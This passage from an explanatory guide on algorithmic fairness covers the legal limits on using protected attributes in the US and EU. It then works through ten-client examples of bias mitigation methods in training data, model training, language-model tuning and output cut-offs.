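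However, the mistakes are often related to the decisions, because neighbourhood is also related to income. Suppose a bank approves 60% of white applicants, all of whom live in mostly white areas. It also approves 60% of Black applicants in mostly white areas, but only 40% of those in mostly Black areas. If Black applicants are evenly split between the two, their overall approval rate is 50% and the true gap is 10 points. If the bank infers race from area alone, it will measure a gap of 20 points, so an estimate can overstate a gap as well as understate it.

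Estimated attributes are better suited to measuring gaps across thousands of people than to making decisions about one person. If a lender set separate cut-offs by estimated race, many people would get the wrong one. The lender would also still face the legal problem, because it would be deliberately using names and addresses as a stand-in for race. A better way to check a measured gap is to ask a sample of customers for their race, where the law allows it, and see how often the estimates are right.

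### Health care in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Under § 92.210 of its regulations, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of decision support tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the six attributes as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

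*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the federal health department's (HHS) Office for Civil Rights, explains what counts as reasonable. The regulation doesn't require particular steps, and a large hospital with an IT department has to do more than a small clinic. Hospitals can ask vendors which inputs a tool uses, let staff override its decisions and audit how it performs in practice.

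One of the letter's examples is an equation that estimates kidney function differently depending on whether the clinician enters "Black" or "non-Black". Its use led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists for Black patients. A hospital could switch to a version that leaves race out. According to the letter, race is a more suspect input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose.

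A hospital that sets separate cut-offs by race on a vendor's scores would therefore be adding the kind of input that regulators scrutinise most. But a tool can do harm without that input. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs and did not use race, so the general ban would have applied to it, but the duties to identify and reduce risk would not.

Section 92.210 was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the section 1557 regulations that dealt with gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those parts, which do not include § 92.210, and confirms that the rest remain in force.

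Disparate impact now has less regulatory support here too. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its regulations under Title VI, a separate statute on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes, and HHS, the health department, did the same in July 2026. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Section 1557 uses Title VI's enforcement procedures, so it is less clear than in 2024 how regulators would treat a hospital whose tool produces an unintended racial gap.

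### The European Union

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank can test its model for gaps between men and women under the ordinary data protection rules. Testing for gaps between ethnic groups requires a specific legal basis. Estimating ethnicity from surnames does not avoid this requirement, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive attribute are also special category data.

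Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to provide such a basis, but only for providers (developers) of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced it with a broader Article 4a. Article 4a also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They may process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

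The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the stricter test, according to the National Law Review (2026). Lawmakers restored it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

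- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- It limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
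- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions are easier to meet at some stages than at others. A bank that reweighs its records or adjusts a trained network can use ethnicity once and then delete it. But if it sets separate cut-offs for each ethnic group, it needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. The ban on sharing is an obstacle for a hospital that wants its vendor to correct a classifier, or an employer that would have to send applicants' ethnicity to a language-model provider. Both would have to do the work on their own computers or find data outside the special categories.

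Article 4a permits organisations to process data, but it does not determine whether the resulting decisions are lawful. EU equality directives ban treating someone less favourably because of sex or ethnic origin in employment and in access to services, though they allow limited positive action. Using a separate cut-off for each group can break that ban even if the organisation handled the data correctly.

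The permission also came before the main obligations. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to look for and correct bias in datasets, will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm.

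## Changing the training data

A bank that owns its records can correct them before it trains a model. This is useful because any learning algorithm can then use the corrected data, and the bank can give the data to other teams without telling them how to train. The ten clients from the first section, whose labels have a selection-rate gap of 40 points, show how this correction works.

### Massaging

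Massaging, a method by Kamiran and colleagues, gives some women a positive label and the same number of men a negative one, so the total number of positive labels stays the same. To choose these people, the bank trains an ordinary model on the uncorrected records, uses the scores only to rank people, and relabels those closest to the cut-off.

Among the women with a negative label, F2 has the highest score (0.66, against 0.09 and 0.02), so the bank changes her label to positive. Among the men with a positive label, M4 has the lowest score (0.76), so the bank changes his to negative. This single swap raises the women's positive rate from 2/5 to 3/5 and lowers the men's from 4/5 to 3/5, reducing the gap from 40 points to 0.

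Whether this corrects the data depends on what the label records. The bank's label records income, and F2 has a low income, so her new label is false, and a model trained on it may overestimate what similar people earn. If the label instead recorded a loan officer's past decisions, F2 might have been a good applicant whom the officer turned down unfairly, and the new label might be closer to the truth.

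### Reweighing and resampling

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each record counts in training. (These weights belong to the records and have nothing to do with the weights inside a model.) The weight compares how common a combination of sex and label would be if the two were unrelated with how common it actually is:

weight = P(sex) × P(label) / P(sex and label)

Half of the ten clients are women, and 60% of all the clients have a positive label. If sex and label were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of clients would be women with a positive label. Only 20% are, so each of these women gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

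| Combination | Clients | Expected share | Observed share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | F3, F5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 |
| Women, negative | F1, F2, F4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Men, positive | M1, M2, M3, M4 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| Men, negative | M5 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 |

The two positive women now count as 2 × 1.5 = 3 people and the three negative women as 3 × 0.67 = 2. The men's weighted counts are also 3 and 2, so the weighted gap is 0. However, M5, the only low-earning man, now counts double, so anything unusual about him does too. In a large dataset, this matters only where some combination of group and label is rare.

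For algorithms that can't use weights, the bank can resample by drawing a new training set at random, with each record's chance of selection proportional to its weight. In every draw, M5 is three times as likely to be selected as F1 (2 / 0.67). The new set may contain some clients several times and others not at all.

The formula doesn't depend on the model that will use the weights. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, searched for better weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with sets of random weights between 0 and 2, trains a model with each set, keeps the sets with the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, and mixes and mutates them to produce the next generation. On eleven public datasets, the evolved weights often gave a better trade-off than the formula. Their advantage depended strongly on the fairness goal,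 and they beat the other weighting methods on the most datasets when that goal was demographic parity. The search has to train many models, and it tunes the weights to one type of model, which gives up part of this stage's main advantage.

Closing one gap can also widen another. In the original table, five of the six native clients have a positive label but only one of the four non-native clients does, a gap of 58 points. Massaging promotes F2, who is native, and demotes M4, who is not. All the native clients then have positive labels and all the non-native clients have negative ones, so the gap grows to 100 points. Reweighing widens the original gap to 70 points. A bank that cares about both attributes can compute weights for every combination of sex, ethnicity and label, but the groups soon become very small.

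### How a model relearns the gap

Kamiran and colleagues acknowledge that these methods guarantee nothing about the final model. Their decision trees still had a gap of 3.32 points on the Adult dataset after training on cleaned records. The same can happen with the ten clients if the bank massages the labels, drops the columns for sex and ethnicity, and trains a simple model that uses only whether a client has a university degree. The table below gives the number of positive labels after massaging.

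| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| No university degree | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

The totals are equal because the female graduates have a higher positive rate than the male graduates, which makes up for there being fewer of them. A model without sex as an input can't reproduce that difference. It gives every graduate a score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.4. The average score is then 0.64 for men (3/5 × 0.8 + 2/5 × 0.4) and 0.56 for women (2/5 × 0.8 + 3/5 × 0.4), so a gap of 8 points returns. With a cut-off of 0.5, the bank accepts all the graduates and nobody else. That is three of five men and two of five women, which widens the gap to 20 points. Reweighing leads to the same decisions.

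*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives the general condition. Parity in the data carries over to the scores of an accurate group-blind model if sex does not help predict the label among people who are identical in the remaining columns. The graduates in the table violate this condition, because the rate is 2 of 3 for men and 2 of 2 for women. The bank could let the model use sex as an input, but this would bring back the legal problem of treating applicants differently by sex. Whichever method it uses, the bank should measure the gap in the trained model's decisions on unaltered records.

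One response is to overcorrect. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) changes the group recorded for some people. For example, a man with a favourable label is recorded as a woman, and the rest of the record, including the label, stays the same. The first version of the method does this until the correlation between sex and label is zero. Because other columns can still stand in for sex, a second version searches for the correlation, above or below zero, that gives the best results in the trained model. Across ten benchmark tasks, the method reduced the selection-rate gap by 46.9% on average.

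This method works only if the model uses the protected attribute. If the bank drops the column for sex before training, the altered records are identical to the originals and the method has no effect. It is therefore poorly suited to American lenders, which generally may not consider sex in a credit decision.

### Rewriting whole records

A more thorough approach changes the other columns too. A fair representation replaces a person's attributes with new numbers that keep the useful information but hide the person's group. If these numbers have the same distribution among men and women, any rule that uses only these numbers selects both groups at the same rate. The degree column fails this test among the ten clients, since three men and two women have a degree. A learned representation usually matches the two distributions only approximately, and the more they differ, the larger the gap in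 selection rates can be.

Calmon and colleagues describe an early version from 2013 by Zemel and colleagues, which balances three aims: the new features should look alike across groups, stay close to each person's original features, and let a particular classifier predict the outcome. Their own method, optimised pre-processing, instead sets explicit limits on how different the groups' outcomes may be and how far any record may change. It looks for a randomised rule that turns each record r, including its label Y, into a new record r′ with label Y′. The objective is to

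minimise the difference between the overall distributions of the new and old data

subject to two limits:

|P(Y′ = y | group 1) / P(Y′ = y | group 2) − 1| ≤ ε, for each outcome y and every pair of groups

expected cost of changing r into r′ ≤ c, for every kind of record r

The first limit keeps the groups' outcome rates within a chosen ratio of each other. The second protects individuals by capping the average penalty for changes to each kind of record at c. Someone has to set the penalty for each possible change. If turning a rejection into an approval has a penalty of 1 and c is 0.2, the rule may do this to at most one in five such records. A very high penalty in effect forbids a change. Without this second limit, a perfect solution would be to replace everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The groups would be equal and the overall data would look the same,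 but the records would no longer describe the people they belong to.

Calmon and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 American criminal-justice records that include whether each person reoffended. They set a penalty of 10,000 for changing "did not reoffend" to "reoffended", or for moving someone by more than one category of age or prior offences. Smaller changes had a penalty of 1 or 2. With ε = 0.1, the recorded reoffending rates changed as follows.

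| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The highest rate is now about 10% above the lowest, as ε requires. The method achieved this mostly by relabelling men who had reoffended as not having reoffended. It also moved some young men into the middle age category, and the recorded rate rose for middle-aged white men with one to three prior offences. Who is affected depends on the costs, which the researchers chose only for demonstration.

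Applying the rule to new people requires knowing their group, and it may change two people's identical records into different ones. The experiment used only three columns besides race and sex, with two or three categories each. With many columns, most combinations of values are too rare for reliable estimates, so the organisation has to merge some first.

*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, notes that the guarantee of optimised pre-processing applies to the dataset, not to the model's outcomes. Calmon and colleagues do offer a version for models that are not allowed to use the protected attribute, in which the new label depends only on the rewritten columns. But this makes the optimisation problem harder, and a solver may return a suboptimal solution.

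### Swapping words in text

Language models train on text, which has no column for sex, so counterfactual data augmentation changes the gendered words. A program uses a list of word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen", to write a copy of each sentence with the gender reversed. The model trains on both the originals and the copies in the two-sided version, and only on the copies in the one-sided version.

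Suppose a text has nine sentences about male doctors and one about a female doctor. The two-sided version produces ten of each. The one-sided version produces nine sentences about women and one about a man. This makes sense mainly as further training for a model that has already learned from the original text. Gallegos and colleagues also describe counterfactual data substitution, which swaps each text with a probability of one half. This gives about five of each without making the text longer.

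The method depends on word lists, which are incomplete. A simple swap can also break the grammar, because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her car" but to "him" in "I saw her". It can make a sentence false, for example by changing "she gave birth" to "he gave birth". Paired words can also differ in more than gender, as "master" and "mistress" do. Gallegos and colleagues object more fundamentally that swapping treats groups as interchangeable. It often assumes that there are only two genders, and it ignores that groups are mistreated in different ways, so a stereotype about one group may make no sense for another.

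Unnatural sentences can also make a model worse at language in general. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, address this by having a larger language model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. They then discard the sentences whose meaning is most uncertain to the smaller model they want to correct, for example the top 30%, and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest. In tests on five models, this reduced gender bias more than plain swapping did and preserved the models' language ability. All five were small by current standards, with at most about a billion parameters.

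A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can use these methods on its own data, and it may not need much text. Gallegos and colleagues cite one project that fine-tuned a model on as few as ten strongly biased examples, after replacing the gendered words with neutral ones. Another project built a training set from the least biased 10% of a collection of job adverts.

### Curating text for language models

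Developers can also change the data before a language model's original training, but testing this takes a lot of computing time because every change requires training a new model. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced that time by using small models trained on about 100 million words. Each experiment took around 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. They measured bias by how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to an alternative.

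Two-sided gender swapping made the training text about 59% longer and clearly reduced bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences, as a control for the extra length, reduced bias only slightly. Using a language model to randomly swap references to both gender and race reduced bias even more than two-sided gender swapping, and slightly improved the trained model's performance.

They also tried removing toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the text. Deleting them reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely helped surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting brought in that model's own biases. These comparisons are strong evidence that the content of the deleted sentences mattered. But how often a model prefers stereotyped sentences is only weakly related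 to how fairly it treats people in use, and the researchers recommend confirming any promising method on larger models.

Filters also remove harmless text about the groups they are supposed to protect, which such tests can miss. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages and counted the mentions of named people that each one removed. A widely used list of sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women but 2.3% of those of Western men. Filters for general quality did not show this pattern, but they are poor at finding toxic text. One removed 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that other filters had marked as harmful.

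A follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The same word list accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates the error rate in ordinary use, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

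Developers can also select sources carefully instead of filtering text with crude word lists. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch training corpus whose developers left out Reddit and the general web archive Common Crawl and chose mostly curated and moderated sources, hoping to include less harmful bias. Such selection can also leave groups out, because some communities write mainly in the excluded sources. With either approach, developers can count how often the text mentions each group before and after the selection or filtering, and read a sample of the text they plan to discard.

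## Changing how the model is trained

A bank can clean its data and still train an unfair model on it. In-processing builds the fairness goal into training, so the bank can decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups.

### Splitting by income but not by sex

A decision tree grows one question at a time. To choose a question, the algorithm calculates how mixed the labels would be in the two resulting groups. A common measure is the Gini index. For a group in which a share f₊ of people have the positive label and a share f₋ the negative one, it is

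1 − (f₊² + f₋²)

The index is 0 if everyone has the same label and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. To score a question, the algorithm averages the indices of the two groups it creates, weighted by size. The ten clients start at 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. Asking whether a client is native lowers the index to 0.32, the largest reduction of any yes/no question about a single column.

Kamiran and colleagues changed this criterion by also calculating the index for sex. A good question now separates high incomes from low ones but leaves men and women mixed. A simple way to combine the two aims is to subtract the reduction for sex from the reduction for income. The table shows the result for four questions, before and after also subtracting the reduction for ethnicity.

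| Question | Income | Sex | Ethnicity | Score protecting sex | Score protecting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the client native? | 0.163 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.163 | −0.317 |
| Does the client have a university degree? | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.060 | −0.020 |
| Does the client work in education? | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.037 | 0.033 |
| Is the client male? | 0.080 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.420 | −0.420 |

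If the bank protects only sex, the question about ethnicity scores best. Three of the five men and three of the five women are native, so the answer gives no information about sex. A tree that stops there accepts three men and three women, which closes the sex gap, and it predicts eight of the ten incomes correctly. But because an objective protects only the groups named in it, the tree also accepts all six natives and none of the four non-natives, the same 100-point gap that massaging caused.

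Once the score includes ethnicity, the best question is whether the client works in education. Rejecting the three clients who do leaves an ethnic gap of 8 points, in favour of non-natives. It also brings back a 20-point gap between men and women, and the tree predicts only seven incomes correctly.

Kamiran and colleagues found that changing the splits did not significantly reduce the selection-rate gap on the Adult dataset unless they also relabelled the leaves of the finished tree. They called this a "surprising failure" and left the reason an open question. Part of the reason may be that the index uses squares, so moderate gaps add little to the penalty. In the table, accepting only graduates creates a 20-point gap between men and women, but the penalty for that question is just 0.020. *FAHT* (2019) describes a tree for data that arrive continuously, in which each split is scored instead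 by how much it reduces the measured discrimination.

### Setting a limit on the gap

A more general method lets the bank state the largest gap it will accept. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from this problem, where h is the model and ε the limit:

minimise error(h), subject to |P(h = 1 | A = a) − P(h = 1)| ≤ ε for each group a

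The limit ε applies to the difference between each group's selection rate and the overall rate. If there are equal numbers of men and women, ε = 0.05 therefore allows their selection rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points.

Ordinary learning algorithms can't handle such limits, so the method turns each one into a price. The result is an expression called the Lagrangian:

L = error + Σ λₖ × (disparity k − ε)

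Each λₖ is the price of exceeding one limit. The method looks for a model that makes L as small as possible while the prices make it as large as possible, in alternating steps:

1. Set all the prices equal, so that they cancel out and the first model is an ordinary one.
2. Train a model at the current prices.
3. Measure its selection rates, and shift the prices towards the limits it breaks.
4. Repeat until neither a different model nor different prices could change the average result by more than a small tolerance.

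The training step needs only an algorithm that can use weighted records. Suppose the two groups are equally large and men have the higher selection rate. The fairness penalties add d to the loss for accepting any man and subtract d from the loss for accepting any woman, while an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1. For a high-earning man, the loss is then 1 for rejection and d for acceptance, so his record counts as an acceptance with weight 1 − d. For a high-earning woman, the loss is 1 for rejection and −d for acceptance, so her weight is 1 + d.

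| Clients | d = 0 | d = 0.4 | d = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | accept, 1 | accept, 1.4 | accept, 2.2 |
| Women, negative | reject, 1 | reject, 0.6 | accept, 0.2 |
| Men, positive | accept, 1 | accept, 0.6 | reject, 0.2 |
| Men, negative | reject, 1 | reject, 1.4 | reject, 2.2 |

When d is 0.4, the weights resemble those of reweighing, and at 1.2 some labels flip, as in massaging. But reweighing and massaging use only the records, whereas here the bank sets d by checking what the trained model does.

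Suppose the model again uses only the degree column, and the bank allows a 10-point gap. While d is below 1, training produces a model that accepts only graduates, with three errors and a 20-point gap. That gap is over the limit, so d rises. Once d is above 1, training produces a model that accepts everyone, with four errors and no gap, so d falls. It settles around 1, and about half the rounds produce each model.

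The method produces a randomised classifier, which means the bank picks one of the trained models at random for each new client. An even mix of the two has a gap of exactly 10 points and makes 3.5 errors on average. No fixed rule based on the degree column can stay within the limit with so few errors. But the decision for a client without a degree now depends on a coin toss, so the client might get a different answer by applying again. A bank would struggle to justify this to someone it turned down.

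Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search, which trains a model for each of many values of d and lets the bank choose among them. This is practical for two groups. With four groups, the bank would have to search over three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which would take too many training runs.

In tests on four public datasets, with values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1, the main method greatly reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, though the loss was larger on Dutch census data about who has a prestigious occupation. The limits hold for new people only up to a sampling error, which for most kinds of model shrinks with the square root of the group's size. A group with 100 records therefore has about ten times the error of one with 10,000.

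### Training against an adversary

With neural networks, two models can be trained together, as Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) do in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. The predictor estimates an outcome, such as income, and the adversary is trained to predict the person's sex from the predictor's score. If the adversary does no better than it would without the score, the score carries no information about sex and demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the score helps it only by adding information about sex that the label doesn't provide.

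Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps. Write g for the direction that increases the prediction error fastest, and h for the direction that increases the adversary's error fastest. An ordinary step moves the predictor's weights against g. Adversarial debiasing moves them against

g − proj_h(g) − αh

The middle term removes the part of g that lies along h, so that improving the predictions doesn't help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary perform worse, and α controls the strength of this effect.

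A predictor with two weights shows why both terms matter. Let g = (2, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.25, with a step size of 0.1. The errors change approximately as follows.

| Weights move against | Prediction error | Adversary's error |
|---|---|---|
| g | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| g − αh | −0.45 | −0.175 |
| g − proj_h(g) − αh | −0.05 | +0.025 |

Without the middle term, the step still helps the adversary. The full rule hurts the adversary but loses most of the improvement in prediction. With α above 0.5, this step would make the predictions worse.

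Zhang and colleagues aimed for equalized odds on the Adult dataset. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became almost equal.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The true positive rates converged because the model recognised fewer high-earning men, 1,840 instead of 2,062. It recognised almost no additional high-earning women. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the prediction is for. A bank that looked only at the difference between the rates would miss the drop for men. The selection-rate gap also shrank, from 17 points to 10, but equalized odds does not require equal selection rates.

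Adversarial training is unstable because each model's task changes as the other learns. If the adversary is too weak, it can fail even though a gap remains. If α is too large, the predictor can make the adversary fail by giving everyone the same score. In the Adult experiment, early versions got stuck at poor solutions, often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues had to increase α gradually and shrink the predictor's steps. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", since wrong settings quickly make training diverge. Their proof that it reaches the fairness goal assumes that training converges and that certain mathematical conditions hold, which they concede isn't true of most neural networks. A bank should therefore measure the error rates directly rather than treat the adversary's failure as proof of fairness. Savani and colleagues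 later applied the adversarial idea to networks that were already trained.

### Adding a fairness term to a language model

Surveys of language models call this stage in-training. One common technique adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Gallegos and colleagues describe a penalty for K pairs of words, such as "he" and "she":

λ × (1/K) × Σ |log(P(first word) / P(second word))|

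Suppose that after "The doctor said that", a model gives "he" a probability of 0.08 and "she" 0.02. The penalty for this pair is λ × log 4, or about 1.39λ, and it is zero when the two are equally likely. A larger λ pushes the model harder to equalise them. Developers have to choose the sentences carefully, because after "My sister said that" the same penalty would push the model away from the right pronoun.

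Other penalties act inside the model, for example on embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent words. Gallegos and colleagues expect these penalties to be less effective because bias in embeddings is only weakly related to bias when the model is used. They also note that few experiments have compared in-training methods with each other.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Developers usually add such penalties during fine-tuning, using a dataset that is tiny compared with the original training text. The model can lose abilities that the new data don't exercise, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for particular tasks lowered general capability scores by 33.2 points on average. Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of queries that were not about food before fine-tuning on nutrition, and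 10.7% afterwards. These tasks were unrelated to fairness, but fairness fine-tuning changes weights in the same way.

One remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replay greatly reduces forgetting, but that some remains because a model's capacity is limited. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model rarely has the original data, but it can have the model generate similar text. Smaller training steps also help, but training then takes many more of them.

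Another remedy is to train only a small number of weights. Gallegos and colleagues describe a project that froze over 99% of a model's weights before fine-tuning it on sentences about gender and other stereotypes. A developer can also freeze the whole model and train an adapter, a small set of additional weights. Training so few weights also takes less compute.

### Tuning on biased and unbiased answers

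Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Allam (2024), in *BiasDPO*, applied one version, direct preference optimisation, to more than 1,100 pairs about gender, race and religion. One prompt asks for the pronoun of a nurse whose sex the text leaves open. The unbiased answer is that the sentence doesn't settle it, and the biased one is "she", because nurses are usually women. The loss for each pair is

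−log σ(β × [log(P(unbiased) / P₀(unbiased)) − log(P(biased) / P₀(biased))])

P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the unbiased answer and halves the probability of the biased one, then with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22. A smaller β lets the model move further from the original.

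Allam tuned Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, and tested it on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal stereotypes. With a variant of this loss, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%. In another test, which measured the toxicity of generated text, the score improved slightly overall but worsened for text about race and religion.

Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, repeated the method on newer models, using the gender questions in BBQ. The text answers some of these questions, while others are ambiguous and the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. The capability score is the average of three tests of science, mathematics and everyday physical knowledge.

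| Model | Ambiguous questions | Answerable questions | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 92.4 → 95.7 | 89.4 → 86.9 | 73.1 → 73.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.5 → 94.1 | 86.6 → 83.5 | 68.2 → 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0 → 80.3 | 81.2 → 81.0 | 75.5 → 67.5 |

On the first two models, the gain on ambiguous questions came with a similar loss on answerable ones. The models may just have become more likely to answer that the text doesn't say. Llama improved more clearly on BBQ but lost eight points of capability. Preference tuning on another dataset, GenderAlign, harmed Llama far more, lowering its accuracy to 35.2 on ambiguous questions and 39.3 on answerable ones. Lan and colleagues ran these tests to show the merits of their own method, so another team might find better settings for the other methods.

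Their method, Acmite, trains an adapter with two added loss terms, which make the model's answer depend less on a stereotype placed in front of the prompt. The adapter switches on only when a prompt resembles a known stereotype. On Phi-4-mini, keeping it always on reduced accuracy on the physical-knowledge test from 77.2 to 69.2, while switching it on selectively kept accuracy at 76.9. On Llama, the capability score was 74.3 with Acmite, much closer to the original model's score than it was with preference tuning.

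Preference tuning shares the decision tree's weakness, since the preference pairs define what counts as bias. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 8B with three methods on a general dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They then showed the model tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard English, and measured which traits it associated with the writers. The tuning barely changed these covert associations, although associations with openly named racial groups were easier to shift. Ordinary fine-tuning before the preference tuning made the biases harder to change.

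Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the original Llama 3 70B with the version Meta tuned to follow human values. The tuned model agreed with openly racist statements in 8.1% of cases, down from 49.6%. But when asked to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", it linked "black" to the negative word in 91.4% of cases, up from 64.1%. Sun and colleagues argue that the tuned model no longer treats "black" and "white" as racial terms, so its safeguards don't activate. However, the result may reflect associations with colours more than with people. When the prompts used names typical of Black and white Americans instead, the figure was 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random pairing.

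The evidence is more encouraging for stereotypes linked to names, which also appear on job applications. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel et al., 2024) examined millions of interactions with six OpenAI models and found that reinforcement learning after the original training significantly reduced stereotypes linked to users' names. The study covered how chatbots treat their users, so an employer would still need to test how a model ranks applicants.

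In preference tuning, *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) treats the reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, as a classifier that must identify the answer people preferred. Developers can then set an explicit limit on how much the reward model's results differ between groups, much as Agarwal and colleagues do for loan decisions.

### When to intervene in training

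The main argument for intervening at this stage is that it gives direct control over the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. A bank can train the model at several values of ε, α or λ, see how much accuracy it loses for each further point of fairness, and choose accordingly.

Changing how a model is trained requires full access to training, which the hospital and the employer don't have. It also takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues' method trains a new model in every round, and in the worst case halving the tolerance quadruples the number of rounds. This is practical for a model that trains in minutes. For large language models, *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) warns that changing the training objective adds significant computation, which makes many such methods hard to use.

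Many methods also work for only one type of model. A new splitting criterion works only for decision trees, and adversarial debiasing needs a model that learns by gradually adjusting its weights. A bank that expects to change its type of model should prefer the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which needs only an algorithm that accepts weights on the training examples. With any of these methods, though, the bank has to retrain its model if its lawyers or regulators later ask for a different fairness measure.

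## Adjusting the model's outputs

An organisation can switch fairness measures by changing how it uses the model's outputs, without retraining the model. The bank can do this with its own scores, and the hospital with the scores it gets from its vendor.

### Separate cut-offs

In the ten-client example from Kamiran and colleagues, a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone leads the bank to accept four of the five men and three of the five women. If it raises the men's cut-off to 0.8 and keeps the women's at 0.5, it also rejects M4, who scored 0.76. It then accepts three people from each group, and the selection-rate gap falls from 20 points to 0. (American law generally forbids employers and lenders to set separate cut-offs by race or sex.)

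M4 loses his offer as a result, although he has a high income and the bank accepts two women who scored 0.66. Rejecting him is the bank's second mistake, because it was already accepting F2, who has a low income. The bank could instead leave the men's cut-off alone and lower the women's to 0.05, which would add F1 and give four acceptances in each group. That also adds one mistake, because F1 has a low income, but nobody loses an offer. Both solutions satisfy demographic parity, so the choice may depend on how many offers the bank can afford.

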